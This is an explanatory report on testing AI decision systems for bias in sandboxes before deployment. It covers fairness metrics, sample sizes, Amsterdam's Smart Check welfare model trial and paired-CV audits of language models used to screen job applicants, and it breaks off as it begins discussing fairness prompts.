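# Testing AI decision systems for bias in sandboxes before deployment

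## What it means to test a decision system for bias in a sandbox

A decision system is software whose score, ranking or recommendation determines how an institution treats someone, or helps its staff decide. Banks use such systems to grade loan applicants, employers to sort CVs, welfare offices to choose claims to investigate, and hospitals to identify patients at risk. Here, a system is biased if its outcomes or errors differ systematically between groups of people without an accepted justification. To find bias before the system does damage, testers can run it in a sandbox, a setting that resembles real use but where the output harms nobody or supervision keeps the harm small.

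People use "sandbox" for two quite different arrangements, and run several kinds of test in them. Bias also has to be measured numerically, and a system can look even-handed on one measure but biased on another, even when both are calculated from the same records.

### Two meanings of the word

The older meaning comes from computing. The definitions in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe a restricted environment that keeps untrusted software away from system resources it has no permission to use. Testing a decision system requires this isolation as well as plausible cases for the system to decide. Another US government definition, the eCQI Resource Center's *Sandbox*, requires a sandbox for testing clinical decision support to hold enough realistic data to mimic the clinical system. A technical sandbox is therefore an isolated environment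 in which a system runs on realistic inputs while its outputs affect nobody.

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a public authority supervises the development or testing of a system for a limited time under agreed conditions. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, began using it in 2016 for firms whose products did not fit well into existing rules. Regulators around the world copied the scheme, and the EU's AI Act now has its own version.

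A test can take place in a sandbox that is both regulatory and technical. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock for makers of medical AI. Within it, some developers run their product in a controlled data environment, which is a technical sandbox. In the FCA's similar *Supercharged Sandbox*, the regulator selects the firms, sets the dates, and supplies a secure cloud environment with computing power and synthetic datasets. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* calls this type a hybrid. The Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026) counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, including 46 regulatory, 15 operational (roughly, technical) and 13 hybrid.

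The difference matters when a company announces that its product has been through a sandbox. Seven products took part in the Airlock's second phase, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), and for four of them the testing consisted of a workshop in which experts discussed scenarios. A workshop may well be useful to a regulator, but it produces no error rates to compare between groups.

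### Five kinds of test

The tests below are ordered from least to most like real use. The first few are only roughly in order, because a test can represent people realistically but not consequences, or the reverse.

A replay test runs the system on stored past cases whose outcomes the tester knows. Because the real decisions have already been made, the system's decisions in the test can't harm anyone, though a careless tester can still leak the records. According to *Building on the Spirit of Exploration* (Robin, 2025), the Airlock's virtual environment allows this kind of test on de-identified patient data, as well as tests on synthetic data. Earlier decisions shaped the records used in a replay, and more data does not fix this. For example, a bank knows whether a customer repaid only if it lent the money, so a replay provides little evidence of how the people it refused would have fared.

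A paired test gives the system inputs that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the name at the top of a CV, and compares the answers. It runs the real system on applicants who are at least partly invented, and in a sandbox no one gains or loses a job because of the result. The test is easier to run because it needs no record of who turned out to be a good employee. It also shows cause, since if only the name changed, the name must explain any difference in score. But it misses bias that comes through other information in the input. A system that marks down career breaks would score the two CVs the same and still disadvantage women, if women have more career breaks.

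A simulation test runs the system on an artificial population whose members respond to its decisions over time. The decision rule can be the real one, but the people and their reactions are assumptions written in code, so nobody can be harmed. Simulating these reactions lets the tester study feedback. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for this kind of analysis, starts from the observation that decisions change the environment, which then alters later decisions. For example, a lender's refusals could weaken applicants' finances and make their next applications look worse. Because the results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, *FairSense* varies them to find which most influence long-term fairness.

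In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases in its intended setting, but the people making the decisions do not see its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "shadow trial" as another name for this. Live cases reflect the current case mix and working habits, which *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes old training data may not capture. Patients or applicants get the decision they would have got anyway, so the system can harm them only if its output leaks to staff or its data leaks to outsiders.

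*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows how far replay and silent results can diverge. The team's model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a held-out fifth of the original data, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. On new patients, with clinicians blind to its predictions, it scored 0.50. Much of the drop came from a difference in image file format, which no replay of the original images would have exposed. After the team matched the formats, the score on the same patients rose to about 0.85.

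A live pilot is a limited period of real use under extra supervision. Almost nothing except the supervision is artificial, and any harm would fall on the people the system helps make decisions about. A pilot is by definition outside a technical sandbox, but it can be part of a regulatory one. *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes ecosystem* notes that the AI Act's sandboxes may include tests in real-world conditions, and the FCA's *Supercharging the digital sandbox* describes a service called AI Live Testing, in which firms try out models alongside the regulator. Of these tests, only a pilot shows what staff do with the output, though it may overstate how carefully they check it. The MHRA warns that users may check an accurate device less closely as they get used to it, and a short pilot could end before that happens.

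Organisers use these names differently, so it helps to ask what was tested, whose data was used, and who saw the result. The Airlock's "simulation environment" is the workshop mentioned above. Its "real-world environment" places a product in a clinical setting but uses retrospective or synthetic data and keeps the product separate from decisions about care. In this report's terms, that is closer to a replay test than to a live pilot.

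Whether a test can catch a bias also depends on the stage of development at which the bias entered. Developers choose what to predict, often a convenient stand-in for what they care about. They collect data, which may cover some groups thinly. Someone labels the data, and the labels can reflect that person's or institution's habits. Developers build the model, perhaps forcing one pattern onto groups that differ. They set the threshold, the score above which the system acts. They evaluate the system on test cases that may have the same gaps as the training data. Finally, people use the output, sometimes in ways the developers never planned. Apart from the threshold, these stages broadly follow *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019).

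### Measuring errors group by group

Most fairness measures start from four counts. A system might flag people it predicts will default on a loan, or people it predicts have a disease. To get the counts, the tester compares the flags with who actually defaulted or had the disease, separately for each group.

| | Has the property | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the person | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
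| System does not flag the person | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

With n for the number of people in the group, the usual measures are these:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / n |
| Flagging rate | (TP + FP) / n |
| True positive rate (TPR): share of true cases the system finds | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − TPR |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) |
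| False positive share | FP / n |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) = 1 − false discovery rate |
| Selection-rate ratio | Group's rate of favourable outcomes / rate of the most favoured group |

The false positive rate, the false positive share and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse. All three start with the number of people wrongly flagged. The false positive rate divides that number by everyone who should not have been flagged, the false positive share by everyone in the group, and the false discovery rate by everyone who was flagged. A figure of "5% errors" in a press release could be any of the three.

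The selection-rate ratio can hide a disparity when being flagged is unfavourable. In hiring, a flag usually means a place on the shortlist, so the favourable rate is the share of people flagged. In a fraud check, it is the share not flagged. If a welfare office investigates 2% of one group and 4% of another, the favourable rates are 98% and 96%. Their ratio is about 0.98, which is close to parity, even though the second group is investigated at twice the rate of the first.

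If the system gives a score instead of a yes or no, testers also check calibration, which means that people with the same score are equally likely to have the property being predicted, whatever their group. Paired tests don't include the true answer for each case, so they can show gaps in scores or selection rates but not in error rates.

### Why the measures cannot all agree

The best-known quarrel over these measures concerned COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first finding followed from the second, given that the groups' recorded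 reoffending rates differed. The proof rests on one identity:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \times \mathrm{TPR}$$

The identity follows from the table of counts alone. A group of n people contains pn true cases, and the system correctly flags a share TPR of them, so TP = TPR × pn. It wrongly flags a share FPR of the other (1 − p)n people, so FP = FPR × (1 − p)n. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is FP/TP, which equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting the expressions for TP and FP and solving for FPR gives FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

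If a system has the same PPV and the same TPR in two groups, everything on the right-hand side is equal except p/(1 − p), so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the base rates are 30% and 10%, and in both groups the system flags 80% of true cases and 60% of its flags are correct. In the group with the higher base rate, it makes 240 correct flags and 160 wrong ones, so it wrongly flags 23% of the 700 people without the property. In the other group, it makes 80 correct flags and about 53 wrong ones, so it wrongly flags about 6% of the 900 people without the property.

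Two kinds of system are exceptions. The first never flags anyone wrongly, so its PPV is 1, its FPR is 0, and the base rate drops out of the equation. The second finds no true cases, for example because it flags no one. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) states the general result as a choice between perfect prediction and equal base rates. Strictly, prediction doesn't have to be perfect, because a system that never flags anyone wrongly can miss some true cases, as long as it misses the same share in each group.

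If flagging rates must match too, even a perfect predictor fails when base rates differ, because it flags each group at exactly its base rate, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out. When base rates differ, a system can have equal flagging rates, equal TPR and equal FPR across groups only if its TPR equals its FPR, according to *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020). Such a system does no better than chance, since it flags people who have the property no more often than people who do not.

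Some pairs of measures are compatible. A system can have equal flagging rates and equal PPV across two groups, but it may then miss most of the true cases in one of them. The flagging rate times PPV equals p × TPR, where p is the base rate, so with base rates of 40% and 10% the system could find at most a quarter of the true cases in the 40% group.

Moving the threshold for one group does not solve the problem either. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a common threshold gives PPVs of 73.1% in group A and 68.5% in group B, but false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%. (The identity implies base rates of about 50% and 30%.) Lowering the threshold for B raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, about the same as A's, and nearly equalizes the false negative rates. But the identity implies that B's PPV then falls to about 54%, so almost half the flags in B would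 be wrong, compared with roughly a quarter in A.

Someone therefore has to choose which measure of fairness to use, ideally before seeing the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing according to the harm each kind of error causes. Equal false negative rates may matter most where a flag only triggers a second look, while equal false positive rates matter most where it leads to detention. A doctor who reads a score and applies one threshold needs calibration. That seems a sensible starting point, but neither mathematics nor a better sandbox will settle the choice. Amsterdam had to make it for a welfare screening model that would affect real claimants.

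### How many people a test needs

In the identity, each rate is known, but a test only estimates the rates from a sample, and in a small sample chance alone produces gaps between groups. Testers therefore set the significance level and the power in advance. The significance level, usually 5%, is the risk of reporting a gap where none exists. Power, usually 80%, is the probability of detecting a real gap of a given size.

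Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the sample a test needs. Suppose a system makes errors about 14% of people in one group and 18% in another. With equal numbers from both groups, each needs

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.14 \times 0.86 + 0.18 \times 0.82)}{(0.18 - 0.14)^2} \approx 1{,}315$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With only 300 people per group, the same test would detect the gap about one time in four. And since the gap enters as a square, smaller gaps get expensive fast: telling 14% from 16% takes about 5,000 people per group.

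These figures apply when 14% and 18% are shares of everyone in each group. If they are false positive rates, only people who should not be flagged count towards the 1,315, so at a base rate of 30% the tester needs nearly 1,900 people in each group. If they are false negative rates, only people who should be flagged count, so at a base rate of 10% the tester needs more than 13,000 people in each group.

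Differences in error rates are hardest to detect in small groups, and extra data about the majority cannot make up for too little data about a minority. If a system makes errors in 18% of a minority's cases and 14% of everyone else's, the test would need more than 700 people from the minority, even with unlimited data on everyone else. If the minority makes up 7% of cases, a random sample has to reach about 11,000 to detect the difference. For only the women in the minority, perhaps 3.5% of cases, it has to reach about 21,000. A tester who can sample each group separately will do better by drawing roughly equal numbers from both, but the records may not contain the people needed to test rare combinations of ethnicity, sex, age and disability.

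When a group is too small, no result is conclusive, however extreme. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum group size for comparing selection rates. If a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the pattern is statistically significant. If it refuses half of people overall, nine refusals in a group of ten are enough. For small groups, the paper proposes a Bayesian test that gives a realistic range of uncertainty at any size, though the range will often be wide.

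Another approach multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population before comparing it with a limit. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) observes that this relaxes the standard as groups shrink. A gap of 40 percentage points in a group that is 1% of the population counts the same as a gap of 0.8 points in a group that is half of it. The weighting makes the estimates manageable, but it weakens protection for small groups, whose outcomes tests already measure least precisely.

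For these reasons, a test that finds no significant gap does not show that the model performs equally well across groups. Singh and colleagues note that a developer who wants to conclude that a model is fair might prefer to reverse the hypotheses and assume the model is unfair unless the data show otherwise. Few small groups would have enough data to pass that test. In the final silent trial by Kwong and colleagues, the model found all six obstructed kidneys among girls, a slightly higher rate than among boys, but six out of six is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 54%.

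## Amsterdam's welfare screening model, tested without consequences and then live

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city tested the model on past applications, found that it was biased, and corrected it. When staff used the corrected model on live applications in 2023, a different bias appeared, and the city abandoned the project.

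Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### What the model was for

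Normally, an Amsterdam caseworker reads each application and passes the doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, gave the Pulitzer Center reporters. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

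*Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes how staff handled flagged applications. One enforcement officer checked whether the application really needed investigating, a second officer then investigated it, and someone in another department made the decision. The main harm from a wrong flag was therefore an intrusive investigation and perhaps a late payment.

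The model was an explainable boosting machine, which scores each feature of an application separately and adds up the results, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application scoring above 0.56 went to the investigators.

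The training data were 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned only from people whom staff had already suspected. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, found that over half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been quicker to see problems in foreigners' files, the model could reproduce that bias even without data on nationality.

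### An objection before the first test

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022, before the city had any results on recent applications, the council advised it to stop. According to the city's own account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city was processing a great deal of personal data to find a few irregularities, and that it was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The same account calls the council's input valuable.

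The second of these reasons doesn't depend on the model being biased. The council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, a model that caught half of the fraud and wrongly flagged only 5% of everyone else would still be wrong in about three flags out of four, even if its mistakes were spread evenly across groups. The city was also looking for serious errors, so the share of applications it wanted to find was probably higher than 3%, but the council's point about proportion holds even if that share was considerably higher.

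The city replied by changing the model. It cut the number of variables, removed age, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. In the Algorithm Register, it defended the model as proportionate by arguing that if the model chose cases better than caseworkers did, it would spare people unnecessary investigations. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that the council would never have approved because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefit system. That may be true, but it does not answer the council's argument. The city's reply about proportionality could at least be tested, because it depended on the model outperforming the caseworkers.

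### The trial without consequences

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Human experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This improved on an ordinary replay test because the experts produced new verdicts on the flagged cases.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable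 groups than the process it was meant to replace.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of the systems governments actually use in employment and welfare. Lighthouse Reports requested Amsterdam's files in January 2023 and immediately received code and documents, but data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records. So the journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was the first of its kind.

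The totals were counts of correct and incorrect flags and non-flags for each of eight ways of dividing applicants, such as by sex, citizenship or parenthood. They covered the past investigations, the trial and the pilot, and the model before and after its correction. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have sent false numbers but says it saw no sign of this. A more practical problem was that the city could not recreate its original split between training and test cases, and some of its figures for the corrected model differed from those in its own earlier report by more than rounding could explain. Dividing people by one characteristic at a time also leaves combinations untested. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women.

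### Who was worse off depends on the measure

Lighthouse Reports published these rates for the original model. The base rates in the first row are calculated from them. Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group with nothing to investigate. For Dutch applicants that is 13.70 / 25.86, or about 53%, so the base rate is 47%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40%, so the base rate is 60%.

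| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (derived) | 47% | 60% | |
| Flagging rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. A defender of the model could cite the last row to argue that it was too lenient with foreigners, while a critic could cite the row above to argue that it was biased against them, and both would be quoting the same records correctly.

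The figures in the table probably show how the model treated people whom staff had already singled out, not ordinary applicants. Base rates of 47% and 60% fit the past investigations, where over half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", much better than a year of new applications. A false positive rate also requires a verdict on people the model did not flag, and in the trial the experts reinvestigated only the people it flagged. However, 17.68% is 29% more than 13.70%, which almost matches the 30% excess that Lighthouse Reports gives for the trial. That 30% may also have come from the past investigations, or the two datasets may have had similar gaps.

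The percentages also give a rough idea of how many people were involved. The smallest whole numbers that reproduce all the non-Dutch figures are 345 applicants, of whom 139 had nothing to investigate, and 183 flags, of which 61 were wrong. If those are the real counts, the 95% range for the non-Dutch false positive share is about 14% to 22%, so the difference from the Dutch 13.70% is borderline. The range for the false positive rate is about 36% to 52%, well above the Dutch 25.86%.

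The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups because an investigation without cause harms the person investigated, and officials wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mostly measured the efficiency of the model's predictions.

That reasoning is sensible, but the false positive share divides by everyone in the group, including people who did have something to investigate. A group with a higher base rate has proportionally fewer innocent members, so the same share of wrong flags means a higher risk for each of them. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share in the table down to exactly 13.70%, the non-Dutch false positive rate would have been 13.70 / 40.3, or 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The model would have passed the city's test, but an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have been almost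 a third more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch applicant. If the concern is harm to people investigated without cause, the false positive rate seems the more natural measure.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training, without changing the case files themselves. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for the other cases.

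In the usual version of this technique, the analyst works out how many cases each combination of group and label would have if the label did not depend on the group, and divides by the actual number. Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented cases, with base rates borrowed from the table above:

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if label were independent of group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
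| Western, worth investigating | 330 | 357 | 1.08 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 370 | 343 | 0.93 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 180 | 153 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 120 | 147 | 1.23 |

Of the 1,000 cases, 510 are worth investigating. If that label were independent of nationality, it would apply to 51% of each group, or 357 of the 700 Western cases and 153 of the 300 non-Western ones. During training, an error on a case with weight 1.23 counts 1.23 times as much as an ordinary error. Features that are common among non-Western applicants therefore raise a score less, because they are less strongly linked to the label in the weighted data. The team needs nationality data to calculate the weights, but the finished model can run without it.

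Reweighting removes the original link whether it came from prejudiced caseworkers or from real differences between applications, and it leaves wrong labels uncorrected. It also balances only the existing data, so the balance may not hold for next year's applicants. A study carried out at the city had already found that fairness corrections don't always have the promised effect. Its author, Goedhart, concluded in 2020 that how much the corrections reduce predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial data, according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, a page from the Dutch statistics office, CBS.

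The correction worked on the city's measure. Lighthouse Reports confirmed that Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the city had corrected only for migration background. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the reweighting widened the gap. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. It isn't clear why the gap widened, but the model may have relied less on features linked to migration and more on others that happened to be common among parents.

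### Whether reducing one bias must worsen another

The reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often than flags on Dutch applicants. The new weights in effect meant that stronger evidence was needed to flag applicants who resembled the non-Dutch group, so the flags that remained were probably more reliable.

From this, Lighthouse Reports concludes that if base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate will invariably increase bias in the false discovery rate, the flagging rate or both. That goes further than Chouldechova's identity, which shows that an imperfect model generally can't bring every gap to zero at once. A model may start far from that limit, so it may be possible to reduce one gap without widening another.

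The city's own example provides a counterexample. Suppose officials had randomly discarded a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. The flagging rate for that group would fall from 53.04% to 39.78%, the false positive share from 17.68% to 13.26%, and the false positive rate from 43.88% to 32.91%, all closer to the Dutch figures. The false discovery rate would stay at 33.33%, because a random cut removes right and wrong flags in proportion. The share of true cases found would fall from 59% to 44%, almost exactly the Dutch level.

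No welfare office should work this way, because the model would miss more of the cases it was built to find and officials would be treating people differently by nationality. But the example shows that reducing one gap can make a model less accurate without widening another gap. In Amsterdam the measures did conflict, as a result of the particular model, data and correction used there.

### The live pilot

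The corrected model went live in a 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's pages give April as the start. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to send fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

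The city's account of the same pilot is milder. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, because if investigations rose and the chance of finding something barely changed, false positives should have risen too. Perhaps the evaluators used a different baseline. "Inconclusive" may well be the better description of the bias results, given the sample sizes discussed below.

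The sources also disagree about the caseworkers' role. In the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city gave up its control group when it needed one, and could have kept it by sending a random share of applications to caseworkers.

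### What could explain the reversal

One plausible explanation for the reversal is that the applicants changed. The trial used applications from the pandemic, and the pilot used applications from more than a year later. If the mix of people or their circumstances had changed, weights tuned to the old data could easily have overcorrected on the new. But a change in applicants could have pushed the bias in either direction. Scoring the pilot's applications with the original model would help test this explanation, because a reversal there too would suggest that the applicants were the cause, not the reweighting.

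Lighthouse Reports suspects that 0.56 was too low a threshold for live use, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a real problem in training data where half the cases had one. If only 7% of live applicants had a problem, and the groups were otherwise alike, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%. For a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The real pilot did better than this, since its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been, but the calculation shows why a threshold set for one population can't simply be reused for another.

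A low threshold explains the excess investigations much better than it explains why the bias reversed. The change in base rates should have worked against a reversal. If the team equalised false positive shares on data like the table's, where 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, the non-Dutch false positive rate was still about 1.3 times the Dutch rate. Nearly all live applicants in both groups have nothing to investigate, so that difference would give non-Dutch applicants a higher false positive share. The pilot found the opposite, so something else must have outweighed this effect.

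Only some applications in the pilot got a verdict. Those the model didn't flag went through the ordinary process, where staff could still refer them for investigation, but problems that nobody noticed would have counted as correct non-flags. This makes the pilot's high ratio of false positives to false negatives weaker evidence for the threshold theory, because false negatives are hard to count when few people look for them. The missing verdicts can't explain the reversal in false positive shares, though, because calculating those shares requires only the number of applicants in each group and a verdict on those who were flagged.

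The verdict "investigation worthy" is a human judgement, and the pilot's errors had the same pattern as the caseworkers' earlier errors, with more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals. If investigators were more inclined to find fault with men and foreigners, fewer flags on those groups would count as wrong, whether a caseworker or the model had made them. The experts in the trial were judging cases in which nothing was at stake, and may have judged differently. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to check. Reviewers who can't see the applicant's sex or nationality could judge a sample of the pilot's files.

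With only 1,600 applications, the 22% difference could be due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, or 80 men and about 98 women. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six. For a 22% difference to be statistically significant, the model would have had to wrongly flag about 18% of men, which seems high when caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in total, rightly or wrongly. Chance may be even harder to rule out in the comparison by nationality, where one group may be much smaller than the other.

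Chance could also have made the correction look more effective than it was. The trial's gap by citizenship may have been partly noise, and the team tuned its model until the gap disappeared. Some of that improvement will often disappear in a fresh sample. The near doubling for non-Western nationals is harder to attribute to chance, and chance doesn't explain why investigations went up.

I can't prove either explanation, but I find the threshold the most convincing reason for the extra investigations, and the reversal probably came from a mix of new applicants and small numbers.

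### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and earlier that month de Zwart had advised ending the pilot. The council agreed in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center reporters.

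De Koning had wanted about 12 more months of testing. By the standard sample-size formula for comparing two rates, detecting a gap between 10% and 12.2% with the usual 80% power takes about 3,200 people of each sex, or four times as many applications as the pilot had. The pilot ran for three months, so collecting that many at the same pace would take a year. The request was statistically reasonable, but the extra evidence would have come from investigating real applicants flagged by a model that its own makers could not show to be fair.

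Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because the old process had never had to pass the test that the model failed. The city promised a report on bias among its staff and has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always told the city so. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to benefits and have not applied.

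## Language models that screen job applicants, tested with paired CVs

Amsterdam could check its model's flags against investigators' verdicts. An employer rarely has comparable evidence about the applicants it turned down, but a paired test doesn't need it. Employers have begun using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to read and score CVs, and researchers now test these models with the paired method they first used on human recruiters.

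### How a paired test works

In the best-known early experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, some with names common among White Americans and others with names common among Black Americans. The CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). A larger experiment on big US companies in 2022 found a gap of 1.6 points.

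A tester can give a language model the same CV twice, changing only the name and anything that has to match it, such as pronouns or an email address. The job description, instructions and model settings stay the same. This works because the model can handle each request without any record of the previous one. Human recruiters would notice two identical CVs, so experiments on them vary the other details at random and use large samples to even out the differences.

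Small mistakes in pairing names with applications can make a model appear biased when it isn't. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe a mistake in their own schedule, which assigned weaker applications to Black names than to White names. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the effect was 0.01 points when the applications were identical.

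Names are also an imperfect stand-in for race and sex. Testers choose them from records that link names to groups. The list in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, draws on US voter and mortgage data and has 40 first names for each of eight groups. But names that suggest a race also suggest a social class, and some are more familiar than others. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked its names and found that perceived class followed perceived race. A gap in how a model treats "Todd Baker" and "Tamika Williams" is therefore a response to everything the two names suggest. Using more names averages out the peculiarities of individual names, but it doesn't remove a class difference found across the whole list.

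### The gap and its error bar

Suppose a tester runs n pairs, each with a White-sounding and a Black-sounding name. Pairs in which both versions get the same answer cancel out. What matters is b, the number of pairs in which only the White-named version gets an interview, and c, the number in which only the Black-named version does:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

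The 95% range is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such pairs, checks whether b and c differ by more than they plausibly would if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way.

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs of CVs. Only the CV with the White name passed the screening in 953 pairs, and only the CV with the Black name passed in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names (range 1.8 to 2.4).

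The total number of disagreements is a poor measure of bias. A later OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120b, gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but these split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421, so its gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Adding a company to the prompt

Earlier studies had found that telling a language model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias in paired tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked with prompts more like a real employer's.

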